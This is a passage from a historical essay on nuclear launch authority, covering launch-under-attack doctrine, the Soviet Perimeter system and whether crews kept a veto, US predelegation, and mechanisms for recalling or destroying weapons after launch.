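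Schelling's objection to keeping the enemy guessing is weaker here. A president who waits for a real attack to land may lose the silo missiles, which gives him a reason to fire before impact that he would not have afterwards. A moderate doubt is also enough to deter the attacker. Suppose Soviet planners expected to destroy 900 of 1,000 missiles if they stayed in their silos, but saw a 30 per cent chance that the president would launch them first, so that the attack would hit empty silos while the American missiles were on their way to the Soviet Union. The average number destroyed would fall to 630.

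By the end of the 1970s, the case for launch under attack in senior reviews rested more on deterrence than on saving missiles. A 1978 Pentagon study found that the option might create "great uncertainty" for Soviet leaders but was not a viable way to maintain an effective ICBM force. It added that a president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The Defense Department under Brown later called the option an interim measure to strengthen deterrence.

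President Reagan put both halves of this position into National Security Decision Directive 13, which the Reagan Library's *NSDD-13* (2011) dates to 19 October 1981. The text of the directive, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, keeps the policy "not to rely on launching our nuclear forces in an irrevocable manner" when warning arrived. Reagan also wanted to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond", and told the armed forces to be ready to launch bombers, which they could recall. Censors removed this passage from an earlier White House release, and it became public only in 2018. The two motives depend on each other, because an adversary will worry about an early launch only if crews could carry one out. But the directive gives priority to uncertainty, and by not relying on early launch, Reagan could keep the option without promising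 to use it.

### The Soviet decision to wait

Soviet leaders faced the same problem with less time. Podvig (2006) compared the two countries' warning systems in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*. In most of his scenarios, the United States could confirm an attack with two independent types of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might have to wait until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10, because its radars are closer to the likely targets and American submarines can fire from nearby waters.

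These limits influenced a Soviet choice in the late 1960s, described in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Rival missile designers disagreed about how to use their weapons, in a dispute known as the "small civil war". The government appointed a commission, which considered launch on warning but recommended ride-out. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so planners could expect many Soviet missiles to survive an attack and be launched afterwards if orders reached them.

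In peacetime, Soviet missile crews had no physical means of carrying out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the political and military leaders would confer and could send a "preliminary command" that made a launch possible but did not order one, so they could send it on uncertain information. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which it normally expected to be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could still decline to respond, for instance if a single explosion looked like an accident. Like the American bombers, this procedure allowed a reversible step before an irreversible one.

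Absorbing an attack before launching meant losing many missiles. In one Soviet document, planners expected only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Such losses were tolerable because the target list was short. American planners in the early 1960s counted about 600 time-urgent targets for their Minutemen, which gave them far more reason to hurry.

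In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards launch under attack, which in Soviet usage meant launching after the first explosions. Engineers hardened missiles and other equipment so that crews could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Decapitation remained a danger, and the Soviet Union relied on backup command posts, including the one behind Perimeter, to address it.

Moscow did not explain any of this to Washington. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly adopted retaliation after an attack as its strategy. The Soviet government thus gave up a chance to reassure the United States about false alarms. American officials might not have believed such a reassurance, though, as they were sceptical of the Soviet pledge in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

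### Evidence against Podvig's account

Some Soviet officials gave Americans a different impression. According to the National Security Archive, the foreign-policy specialist Georgy Arbatov told an American official around 1969 that if warned of an attack, each side would "empty out its silos" at once. The chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, raised a similar possibility in 1970. Later in the decade, American intelligence concluded that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

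This evidence is inconclusive. Arbatov and Semenov were speaking to the people the Soviet Union wanted to deter, so they had reason to make its response sound certain. The ability to launch in three minutes is as useful for firing between the first explosion and the next as it is for firing on warning. Podvig's own figure for launching after a nearby nuclear strike is two and a half to three minutes.

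More serious disagreement comes from specialists. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. In a version of his essay published by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2015), Dvorkin listed launch on warning among the strike types that emerged in the Cold War, and saw no reason to think that current strategies had discarded it. He urged both presidents to abandon the concept and the exercises for it, which would make little sense if Russia had never planned to use it. Podvig has also shifted his emphasis. In 2006 he thought that Russia could not rely on launch on warning in peacetime, but that enabling it in a crisis was "most certainly the primary mission" of the warning system.

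Podvig's account of the procedure rests partly on interviews with Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, and few documents are available to check it against. The account fits the geography and the design of the preliminary command better than the rival view. But Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on sensor data alone. The Soviet Union probably planned to wait for explosions while keeping the ability to fire sooner, so its leaders' restraint depended on procedure and judgement in a crisis.

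### Doctrine since the Cold War

Russia now mentions early launch in public. In its 2020 doctrine, as Podvig quotes it, the government reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 it extended this to data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", a much broader category than ballistic missiles. Both texts allow Russia to respond before anything explodes, but neither requires it to. Podvig suspects that the government may mainly want to make an attacker less certain, since the geography that made early launch so risky for the Soviet Union has not changed.

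American policy has kept much the same form since Reagan. In a later policy document quoted by Podvig, officials denied relying on launch on warning but valued the capability because it "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes". George W. Bush criticised the quick-launch posture as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture in office. Congress had limited their freedom to do so with a 1996 law that, as Burr noted in 2001, prohibited the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration again said that the United States could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so.

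China long depended on a small force that would retaliate after absorbing an attack. In its annual reports on Chinese military power, the US Defense Department has said that China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", Chinese military writers' term for launch on warning. It has cited new early-warning satellites, exercises that rehearse such a launch, and three large fields of ICBM silos. These are a rival's assessments, and China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. But silos are easier for an adversary to locate than mobile launchers, so the new fields give Chinese leaders a reason to want the option that American planners wanted in the 1970s.

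## How Perimeter worked and how much it left to people

Soviet planners had chosen to wait for nuclear explosions before firing back, so they needed a way to retaliate if the first warheads destroyed the Kremlin and the General Staff, the military headquarters that would send the launch order. They built Perimeter for this purpose. Its central component was the command missile, a rocket that carried a radio transmitter instead of a nuclear warhead. In flight, it could broadcast launch orders to the surviving weapons even if explosions had cut the communication lines on the ground.

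Most of what outsiders know about the rest of the system comes from retired officers and engineers. They disagree about the most important point, which is whether a person or a machine would have launched the command missiles.

### From the first alarm to the command missiles

Work on Perimeter began in 1974. Flight tests ran from 1979 to 1986, and six of the seven launches succeeded, while the other partly succeeded. The system entered service in January 1985, before the tests had finished. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified the launches as an exercise of the secret backup system, although they looked like an ordinary test.

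In a real attack, the sequence would have started with the early-warning system. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 handbook, its "missile attack" signal went to the air defence command post and the General Staff's central command post. Podvig adds that the alarm distinguished a single target from a group of targets or a massive launch. The duty officer would then have set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

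If they agreed, they would use portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases", to send the preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one. The command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch on its own, but only after the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's command post were gone.

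Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives a more detailed version, based largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich. Yarynich had spent thirty years in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, and on the General Staff, and he had helped to build Perimeter. In this version the system works through four steps:

1. A senior official switches it on during a crisis. Until then it lies half dormant.
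2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If a link still works and no further signs of attack appear for some time, the system shuts down, because someone who can order retaliation is presumably alive.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

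If the people in the bunker decided to fire, they would launch the command missiles, which would radio orders directly to individual silos. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, recalled that the command missiles' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with over 100 for ordinary Soviet missiles. He also said that in normal conditions an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. Orders already travelled quickly, so the Soviet Union needed Perimeter to provide a channel that would survive an attack.

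The command missiles are the best-supported part of this sequence, since almost every witness describes them and American intelligence observed a test. The roles of the preliminary command and the reserve post are fairly well supported, but Podvig cites a book by Yarynich for both, so his account and Yarynich's are not independent. The length of the waiting period in the third step is less certain, and Thompson gives 15 minutes to an hour only as a likely range. The site of the main bunker is also unclear. The Independent reported in 1993 that Blair had placed it south of Moscow, while others put it under a mountain in the northern Urals. Stories that the system monitored military radio traffic, or could detect how many officers were still alive at their posts, are speculation.

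The evidence about the sensors is also weak, because each witness lists different ones. Korobushin spoke of a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure. Burr and Savranskaya's guide to the interviews, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), describes a design in which light, seismic shock, radiation or atmospheric density could set off the command missiles. False alarms would be much rarer if the system needed a combination of signals than if any one were enough. Suppose each of three kinds of sensor gives a false reading on one day in a thousand, and their errors are independent. If any one of them is enough, the system raises a false alarm on about three days in a thousand. If it needs all three at once, it does so on one day in a billion.

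False signs of attack would not be fully independent, because one Soviet warhead exploding by accident could produce the flash, shock and radiation together. A working link to the General Staff should then stop the process. If the accident had also cut that link, only the crew could stop it.

### What the witnesses said

The main testimony comes from interviews that BDM, an American defence contractor, carried out for the Pentagon around the end of the Cold War. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the interview records. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis by the project's lead interviewer, contains a fuller text of the interviews with General Andrian Danilevich. The table compares this testimony with later accounts.

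| Witness or analyst | Date | Post or background | Who or what would launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | 10 December 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors would trigger the launch and nobody had to push a button. The system was off except in a crisis. |
| Andrian Danilevich | 14 December 1992 | General Staff officer, 1964–90; adviser on doctrine to its chiefs from 1984 | The command missiles existed, but the leadership rejected an automatic trigger as too dangerous. |
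| Vitaly Katayev | 1993 | Senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department | Sensors would trigger the launch after leaders had switched the system on in a crisis. |
| Viktor Surikov | 11 September 1993 | Deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, 1976–92 | His team designed an automatic trigger, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it. |
| Blair | 1993 and 2007 | Former American missile officer and analyst | Automatic in 1993; "semi-automatic" by 2007. |
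| Valery Yarynich | 2009 | Former colonel who helped build Perimeter | The crew in the bunker could launch but did not have to. |
| Podvig | 2025 | Independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces | Someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation. |

Korobushin's statement is the strongest evidence for a machine that fired by itself. He said that a system "in place" at the time would launch every remaining missile even if an attack had killed all the leaders. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he answered only that the system was not on, and did not mention a crew that would notice the mistake.

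Korobushin also had a reason to make retaliation sound certain. He brought up the Dead Hand while discussing Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 American policy document that observers associated with early strikes on the Soviet leadership and its communications. He wanted to show that such strikes would have been futile. The interviewers wrote up his remarks from notes, so nobody can check his exact words.

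Katayev supports Korobushin's account but is not a fully independent witness, because Korobushin was interviewed in Katayev's office and Katayev joined in. The researchers tried to keep their interviewees apart to prevent this kind of influence, but admitted that they could not always do so.

Danilevich spoke four days after Korobushin, in an interview that survives on tape. At first he seems to agree with Korobushin. He said that after seismic readings had shown a massive strike, a missile would go up and signal the "automatic use" of the remaining weapons. Hines pointed out that in the American equivalent someone had to push a button to launch the rocket. Danilevich agreed and said the signal then went out automatically. When asked a little later about a system that would retaliate without any leaders, he called it "a dangerous business because automation is automation". He said the idea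 had gone no further because it could cause an accidental war.

Danilevich may have been using "automatic" to mean two different things. The broadcast from a command missile to the silos was automatic because no officers had to pass it on. A trigger that launched the command missile itself would be automatic in a much stronger sense. This ambiguity may also explain some of the confusion in other accounts, although it cannot explain Korobushin's remark about the button.

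Surikov gives the most specific account of what happened to the trigger. He and his staff designed it to launch the command missiles, using seismic, light and radiation sensors, if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His superior at the institute and Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary in charge of the arms industry, approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it. According to Hines and colleagues, Surikov said Akhromeyev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told them nine months earlier that the trigger was in place.

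Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. His dates also fit the history of the rockets. Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984 and Perimeter entered service in January 1985, so the armed forces could have accepted the command missiles and left out the trigger. Korobushin may have exaggerated, or he may have known of a later change that Surikov had not heard about, but neither record is enough to tell which.

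### Did the crew have the last decision?

Yarynich told Thompson that before 1985 engineers had designed several systems that could retaliate without human involvement, and that the high command rejected them all. His account agrees with those of Danilevich and Surikov. The three men worked in different parts of the Soviet defence establishment, and each had close, independent knowledge of the subject. Soviet documents described by Podvig support their accounts, indicating that the command system never operated in an automatic mode.

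Some specialists have resisted this conclusion. In 1993 Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. The Independent reported that other experts consulted at the time thought this unlikely but possible. In 2009 Burr and Savranskaya left the question open and noted that the historian Steven Zaloga believed the automatic trigger had become operational. Blair later called the system "semi-automatic", which is closer to what Yarynich described.

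The best-supported reading is that a person at the reserve command post had the last decision. There is reasonably good evidence that Soviet leaders rejected full automation, but much weaker evidence about what the crew would have done. Podvig considers the extent of their autonomy unknown. They might have been free to decide whether to fire, or under standing orders to fire once the conditions were met.

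Yarynich insisted that the people in the bunker "can" launch, stressing the word. Thompson objected that such a person would be a soldier with a checklist, underground, surrounded by evidence that an enemy had destroyed the country, and asked whether any officer would refuse. Yarynich answered that he could not say whether he would push the button himself, and that he was not sure it was a button.

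His answer suggests that the crew would have been a weak safeguard, though they would still have made some difference. A dead man's switch, a device that acts when its operator stops responding, would launch the missiles once the leaders went silent. In Yarynich's version, the leaders' silence only transferred authority to the crew, who still had to act for a launch to happen. A crew that froze, argued or waited for another hour would have stopped the launch without having to disobey anyone.

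Giving a crew this authority is a form of predelegation, but the crew can use it only when the sensors indicate an attack and the communication links are dead. If the sensors work, this makes Perimeter safer than giving launch codes to a distant commander at the start of a crisis.

### The automatic mode that leaders refused to announce

Soviet officials once considered something much closer to Schelling's idea of commitment. Podvig cites documents describing a 1980s proposal for an automatic mode that leaders would switch on during a "threatening period", notifying the adversary when they did. The notice would presumably have discouraged the United States from trying to kill the Soviet leaders, because doing so would no longer have offered any hope of preventing retaliation.

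This proposal came closer than anything else in the known Soviet record to deliberately and publicly giving up the power to stand down. It would have removed the crew's decision, and the adversary would have learned of it in time to change course. The proposal did not win enough support among the leadership.

The notice would have dealt with the problem in *Dr. Strangelove*, where nobody hears about the machine until too late. But American officials had no means of inspecting the machine, so they would have had only the Soviet government's word that it was on and that no person could intervene, and they had been sceptical of other Soviet declarations. Leaders who could switch the mode on could presumably also switch it off, so the commitment would have become hard to reverse only after an attack had killed them. This flaw matters less because an attacker planning decapitation is concerned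 with what happens afterwards.

The timing was riskier because, in a severe crisis, American leaders might have taken the notice as a sign that the Soviet Union was preparing to strike. They would also have known that a false reading could now start a war that no person could prevent. Both fears would have made waiting look worse and so raised the deterrence threshold.

Danilevich's worry about accidental war is the clearest recorded reason for rejecting automation in general. It may also explain what happened to this proposal. Akhromeyev's decision on Surikov's trigger may even have been the same decision as the general rejection, but no available account connects the two.

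### Ensuring retaliation

Writers have attributed three purposes to Perimeter: ensuring retaliation, restraining Soviet leaders, and sending a message to the United States. The first has the most support because it explains nearly every feature of the design. The extra-hard silos, the reserve post and the orders sent straight to the missiles all increased the chance that an order would get through after a decapitation strike.

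Danilevich similarly said that designers first tried to make sure nobody could launch a weapon without authority, and then turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. One of Podvig's sources recalled a requirement that an unauthorised launch be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. To guarantee a launch, the designers built many parallel routes for the order, which could come from the General Staff or from the separate command centres of the Rocket Forces, strategic aviation, the navy or the army. Danilevich listed the command missiles last among these routes.

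He also explained why this could be enough without an automatic trigger. The Soviet Union had mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would cause unacceptable damage. By then missiles could launch within seconds and warning had improved, so a group of leaders would have time to confer.

Surikov was much less confident. He told his interviewer that the people who understood Soviet missiles and communications did not believe Soviet forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively. The basic Soviet posture, he said, was therefore pre-emption. Danilevich denied that the General Staff had ever seriously considered striking first. If Surikov was right about the doubts, they were a good reason to build Perimeter, but they also suggest some insiders would not have trusted it.

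### Giving leaders a reason to wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, emphasised a different purpose when they told Thompson that Perimeter was there to keep Soviet leaders from firing too early. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who could be sure of revenge whatever happened. A leader who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, the system would stand down.

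The logic is sound and can be put in the same terms as the attacker's calculation. Let p be a leader's estimate that a warning is real, and s the chance that retaliation will still happen if the leader waits and the attack is real. Let V be the loss the leader attaches to failing to retaliate, and C the loss from starting a war over a false alarm. Waiting has an expected loss of p(1 − s)V, and firing at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. The leader does better to wait as long as

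p < C/(C + (1 − s)V).

Suppose the leader considers the two mistakes equally bad, so that V = C. If there is only a 15 per cent chance of retaliating after an attack, it makes sense to fire once the warning seems more than 54 per cent likely to be real. If a backup system raises the chance of retaliating to 70 per cent, that threshold rises to 77 per cent. If the backup raises the chance to 95 per cent, the threshold is about 95 per cent.

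This effect depended only on what Soviet leaders believed about their own system, so the Americans did not have to know about the system. A human crew could provide the effect as well as a machine could, as long as the leaders expected the crew to fire.

Switching the system on in response to a doubtful warning also exposed the country to errors in the sensors and in the bunker. Yarynich argues that explosions on one's own territory are far easier to confirm than distant launches, so a leader who did this would be trading a larger risk of error for a smaller one.

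It is harder to establish whether anyone built Perimeter for this reason. The claim comes from men recalling a system that one of them had helped to create, and it presents their work favourably. No published Soviet decision mentions restraint as a goal. Thompson links this purpose to the American Pershing II missiles that arrived in West Germany in December 1983, after which Kremlin planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. But engineers had been working on Perimeter since 1974 and testing it since 1979, so the missiles' arrival cannot have been the original reason, though it did make such a system more valuable. Katayev recalled that his department in the Central Committee regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

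Restraint was probably a by-product of assured retaliation, and some of the people involved may have recognised this benefit early on. The benefit is real even if nobody planned it. Leaders who used Perimeter as Yarynich described would have gained time to think, which is the opposite of how a doomsday machine is usually pictured.

### Why secrecy counts against a commitment

The third proposed purpose, sending a message, fits the evidence worst. The Soviet government told neither the United States nor its own arms negotiators about Perimeter. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief negotiator at the time, said he had never heard of it. Neither had George Shultz, who was secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, about it, Woolsey hoped that the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". The United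 States, by contrast, told the Soviets about its airborne command posts.

Soviet leaders wanted Americans to expect retaliation, but they kept Perimeter secret, even though revealing it would have made the threat more believable. When Hines asked how far Soviet security depended on Americans knowing that retaliation was inevitable, Danilevich agreed that it was important to convey this. He said that officials from the defence minister down repeated the threat of a full response to even one American nuclear weapon, although he described these statements as propaganda.

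Secrecy makes sense if the aim was to ensure that the ability to retaliate survived an attack. Thompson reports a fear that the Americans would work out how to disable the system if they knew about it, and an attacker who knew where the reserve post was could target it. Secrecy does not interfere with restraint either. The Americans needed to know about the system only if it was meant as a commitment aimed at them, and for most of the 1980s they did not know about it.

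A government might keep such a system secret in peacetime, when an adversary would have years to find a way around it, and reveal it at the height of a crisis. The proposed automatic mode would have worked roughly this way, but the Soviet leadership rejected it. This makes it harder to interpret Perimeter as a commitment, because the leadership considered adding the announcement that a commitment requires and decided against it.

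Perimeter fails to fit the definition in another way. Leaders who switched it on could still fire at once, or hold back if they survived. They gave up control only over what would happen after their deaths, and they passed that control to other people.

### Where someone could have stopped it

Perimeter affected each of the four stopping points differently. The table compares the crewed version with the automatic mode that the leadership rejected.

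| Stopping point | With a crew at the reserve post | In the rejected automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Not switching the system on | Leaders choose during a crisis. | Leaders choose during a crisis and notify the adversary. |
| Cancelling the order | Possible while the General Staff can still communicate. | Probably the same. |
| Refusal by the crew | The reserve crew can decline. | Nobody is in a position to decline. |
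| Recall or destruction after launch | No known means. | No known means. |

The first stopping point was the strongest in both versions. The system was off in peacetime, and several leaders had to decide to turn it on. But they might send the preliminary command based on sensor data alone, and they had less reason to hesitate because it was not a launch order. If they then died, that early and fairly casual decision would be the last one they made about a launch.

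Cancellation was possible only while the General Staff could still reach the reserve post, and a technical failure could cut the links while the leaders were alive. If that happened, the sensors were the main protection against a launch, because a broken cable without an explosion did not meet the conditions.

Perimeter kept a human veto, but a narrower one than the ordinary chain of command provided. Its command missiles sent orders straight to the silos, bypassing every intermediate level of command. Normally, officers at several of those levels could have questioned or delayed an order. Under Perimeter, only the few people in one bunker had that chance, and one later account puts their number at three. They could prevent the whole launch by refusing, which no single American missile crew could do, but if they agreed, there was probably no one left who could object.

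### Perimeter since the Cold War

Russia inherited the system and appears to have kept it. Yarynich said in 2009 that it was still in place and that engineers were continually upgrading it. Podvig was less impressed and told Thompson it was now "just another cog in the machine". In 2011 the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was operational.

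Outsiders know very little about Perimeter's present form. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, a new national command centre opened in Moscow on 1 December 2014 and took over work that the General Staff's central command post had done for fifty years. If Perimeter still checks whether the General Staff is alive, engineers have presumably had to connect it to the new centre. No public evidence shows whether they also changed the crew's role.

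Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, warned in 2018 that Perimeter might become ineffective after the American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty had banned the land-based missiles that could reach Russian command posts fastest from Europe. His warning assumes that an attack could arrive before leaders had switched the system on, or could destroy the parts it relies on. Soviet engineers had built Perimeter because of these same dangers.

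Yarynich had come to think that Russia should talk about Perimeter. He believed it had restrained Soviet leaders during the Cold War and could now deter foreign ones, but only if they knew about it. Russian officials have since mentioned it more freely, though not in the way he had in mind. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, referred to the "Dead Hand" in a social media post during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two American nuclear submarines to new positions in response. Medvedev reminded a wide audience that the system existed, but he did not say whether it was on, what would trigger it or who could still stop it. An adversary would need to know those things before treating the system as a commitment.

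## Other cases in which states loosened or kept their control

Perimeter allowed a small crew to launch after the Soviet leaders had died. The United States had given some of its senior commanders similar authority about 25 years earlier and, like the Soviet Union, had kept the arrangement secret.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

President Eisenhower began loosening control of nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s with air defence, approving their use to protect American territory from attacking aircraft. Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, quotes the general rule from a 1956 policy paper that the president would determine any authorisation "given in advance".

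In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for wider instructions. Burr (2001) published the resulting instructions, which officials were still revising in May 1960, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. They allowed a few top commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, to use nuclear weapons during a major attack if they had no time or no means to consult the president. Qualifying attacks included submarine missiles fired at the United States, an assault on a large American force abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States. The authority lapsed once a commander could reach the president or a successor. An early draft, held by an online archive and described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*,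 also limited commanders to the weapons they needed and required them to report at once.

For forces overseas, the instructions made little distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet troops and their allies had overrun the Americans in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used them first. Eisenhower had reservations but accepted the risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction.

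He tried to keep the permission narrow. In 1958 he objected that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, still expected a leak. He feared that allied governments would then restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces.

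If Soviet leaders had known about the instructions, they would have had less to gain from killing the president. American officials gave up that advantage by keeping the instructions secret, which suggests that they cared more about reacting quickly and surviving a first strike than about making the threat more believable. Scholars mentioned the instructions in print in the early 1980s, but official documents came out only with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

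Under these instructions, the decision to launch could pass from the president to a general, who was permitted to launch but not required to.

### Plans for a missing president

Kennedy and Johnson seem to have continued the instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. At a meeting in October 1968, Johnson's advisers warned him about the plan for an attack in which the president had died or disappeared. It called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response, treated the two countries separately and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The National Security Archive published a record of the meeting in 2012.

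The Reagan administration tried to ensure that a lawful successor would survive. It prepared several teams that would leave Washington in a crisis, each with a cabinet member who could take over as president. This keeps the decision to launch with a civilian, but officers must first find the successor and confirm their identity, which takes time.

It is unclear whether any predelegation remains. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements remained. Blair, writing for the Arms Control Association, described a modern procedure that keeps launch authority with the president and out of military hands. He considered this paramount.

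### Looking Glass and the command rockets

States can also prepare for decapitation by protecting the people and radios that carry the launch order. According to NTI, as arsenals grew, planners worried less about losing all their weapons at once than about a smaller attack on their leaders.

From February 1961 to July 1990, the Strategic Air Command always had an aircraft in the air with a general and a battle staff on board. It was called Looking Glass because it mirrored the command post on the ground. From 1967 its crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio if an attack had knocked out the underground launch centres. The general could pass on an order from the president or act under any instructions he already held, but the aircraft did not give him any new authority.

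The Emergency Rocket Communications System was another backup. From 1967 to 1991, some Minuteman II missiles in Missouri carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. A crew would record an order and launch the missile, which would broadcast the order to American forces over a wide area.

Perimeter's command missiles used the same idea, but they sent orders directly to the silos. The American rocket sent its message to crews, who still had to authenticate it and carry out the launch. The United States could therefore protect its communications against decapitation while leaving crews the chance to refuse.

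### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each of the navy's ballistic missile submarines. Each submarine's commander keeps the letter in a safe inside another safe, and opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The commander reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The prime minister can reportedly order retaliation, forbid it, leave the choice to the commander, or put the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

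The arrangement works because British crews can fire without a code from shore. The prime minister decides in peacetime, knowing nothing about the attack, and nobody can change the decision after the government is gone. The commander and crew can still refuse to carry it out.

The letters are publicly known to exist, but their contents are secret. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a letter orders retaliation, and a 90 per cent chance that the crew would obey such an order. The attacker would then put the chance of retaliation at 45 per cent, well above the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier example. A prime minister who privately considers retaliation pointless can therefore forbid it without weakening deterrence, provided that nobody finds out. Commitment, by contrast, deters by showing the opponent that the state can no longer choose whether to retaliate.

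### The launch codes said to be all zeros

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a warhead from arming until a code is entered. According to War on the Rocks, it is mainly meant to keep weapons safe in storage and transit, and to prevent anyone who gets hold of one from setting it off.

In 2004 Blair claimed that the Strategic Air Command had made such locks useless on its Minuteman missiles by setting the codes to eight zeros and leaving them that way until 1977. He recalled that the launch crews' checklist included making sure the dials still showed zeros. McNamara, who had ordered the locks, was shocked and angry when Blair told him. The Air Force denied the story to Congress in 2014, stating that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

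Blair had served in a launch centre in the early 1970s, so his account is first-hand, but it rests mainly on his memory. The Air Force had access to records that outsiders lack, but it also had a reputation to protect. No public document shows who is right.

If Blair was right that the command set the unlock codes to zeros, this made it easier for crews to launch without authority but did not make a launch harder to call off. The zeros would have saved time and removed the risk that a code might not arrive. They could not have deterred the Soviet Union, which was not supposed to know about them. Blair wrote in 2020 that in the current system, the launch order carries the unlock codes to the crews.

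The navy went without such locks for much longer. In 1990 thousands of American nuclear weapons at sea still had none, and only human procedures guarded against an unauthorised launch.

### Why bombers can turn back and missiles cannot

A bomber can be recalled after takeoff because its flight is long enough for someone to send a message, and its crew can check that the message is genuine and turn back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff relied on this when they wrote Eisenhower's instructions into orders for individual commanders. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires a commander retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States to warn the crews of manned forces that they may be recalled before reaching the target. A president who regained contact could thus have recalled the manned forces a commander had sent, but not any missiles he had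 launched.

Missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio to destroy them if they veer off course. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser's finding that the Strategic Air Command refused to put such a mechanism on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might learn to detonate them all. Thomas Power, an early head of the command, thought the mechanism would allow people with inside knowledge to "dud" the weapons.

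Unlike a bomber crew, which can ask for confirmation of a suspicious recall message, a missile's receiver can only compare the incoming code with its stored code, so anyone with the right code can destroy the missile. Forged stop orders create a similar problem for AI systems.

### Frankel's proposal for a destruct code

The physicist Sherman Frankel thought engineers could solve this problem. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had each agreed in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or disarm any of its own weapons launched by accident. The United States had deployed nothing that could do this to a missile in flight, and Frankel could find no official study of the idea.

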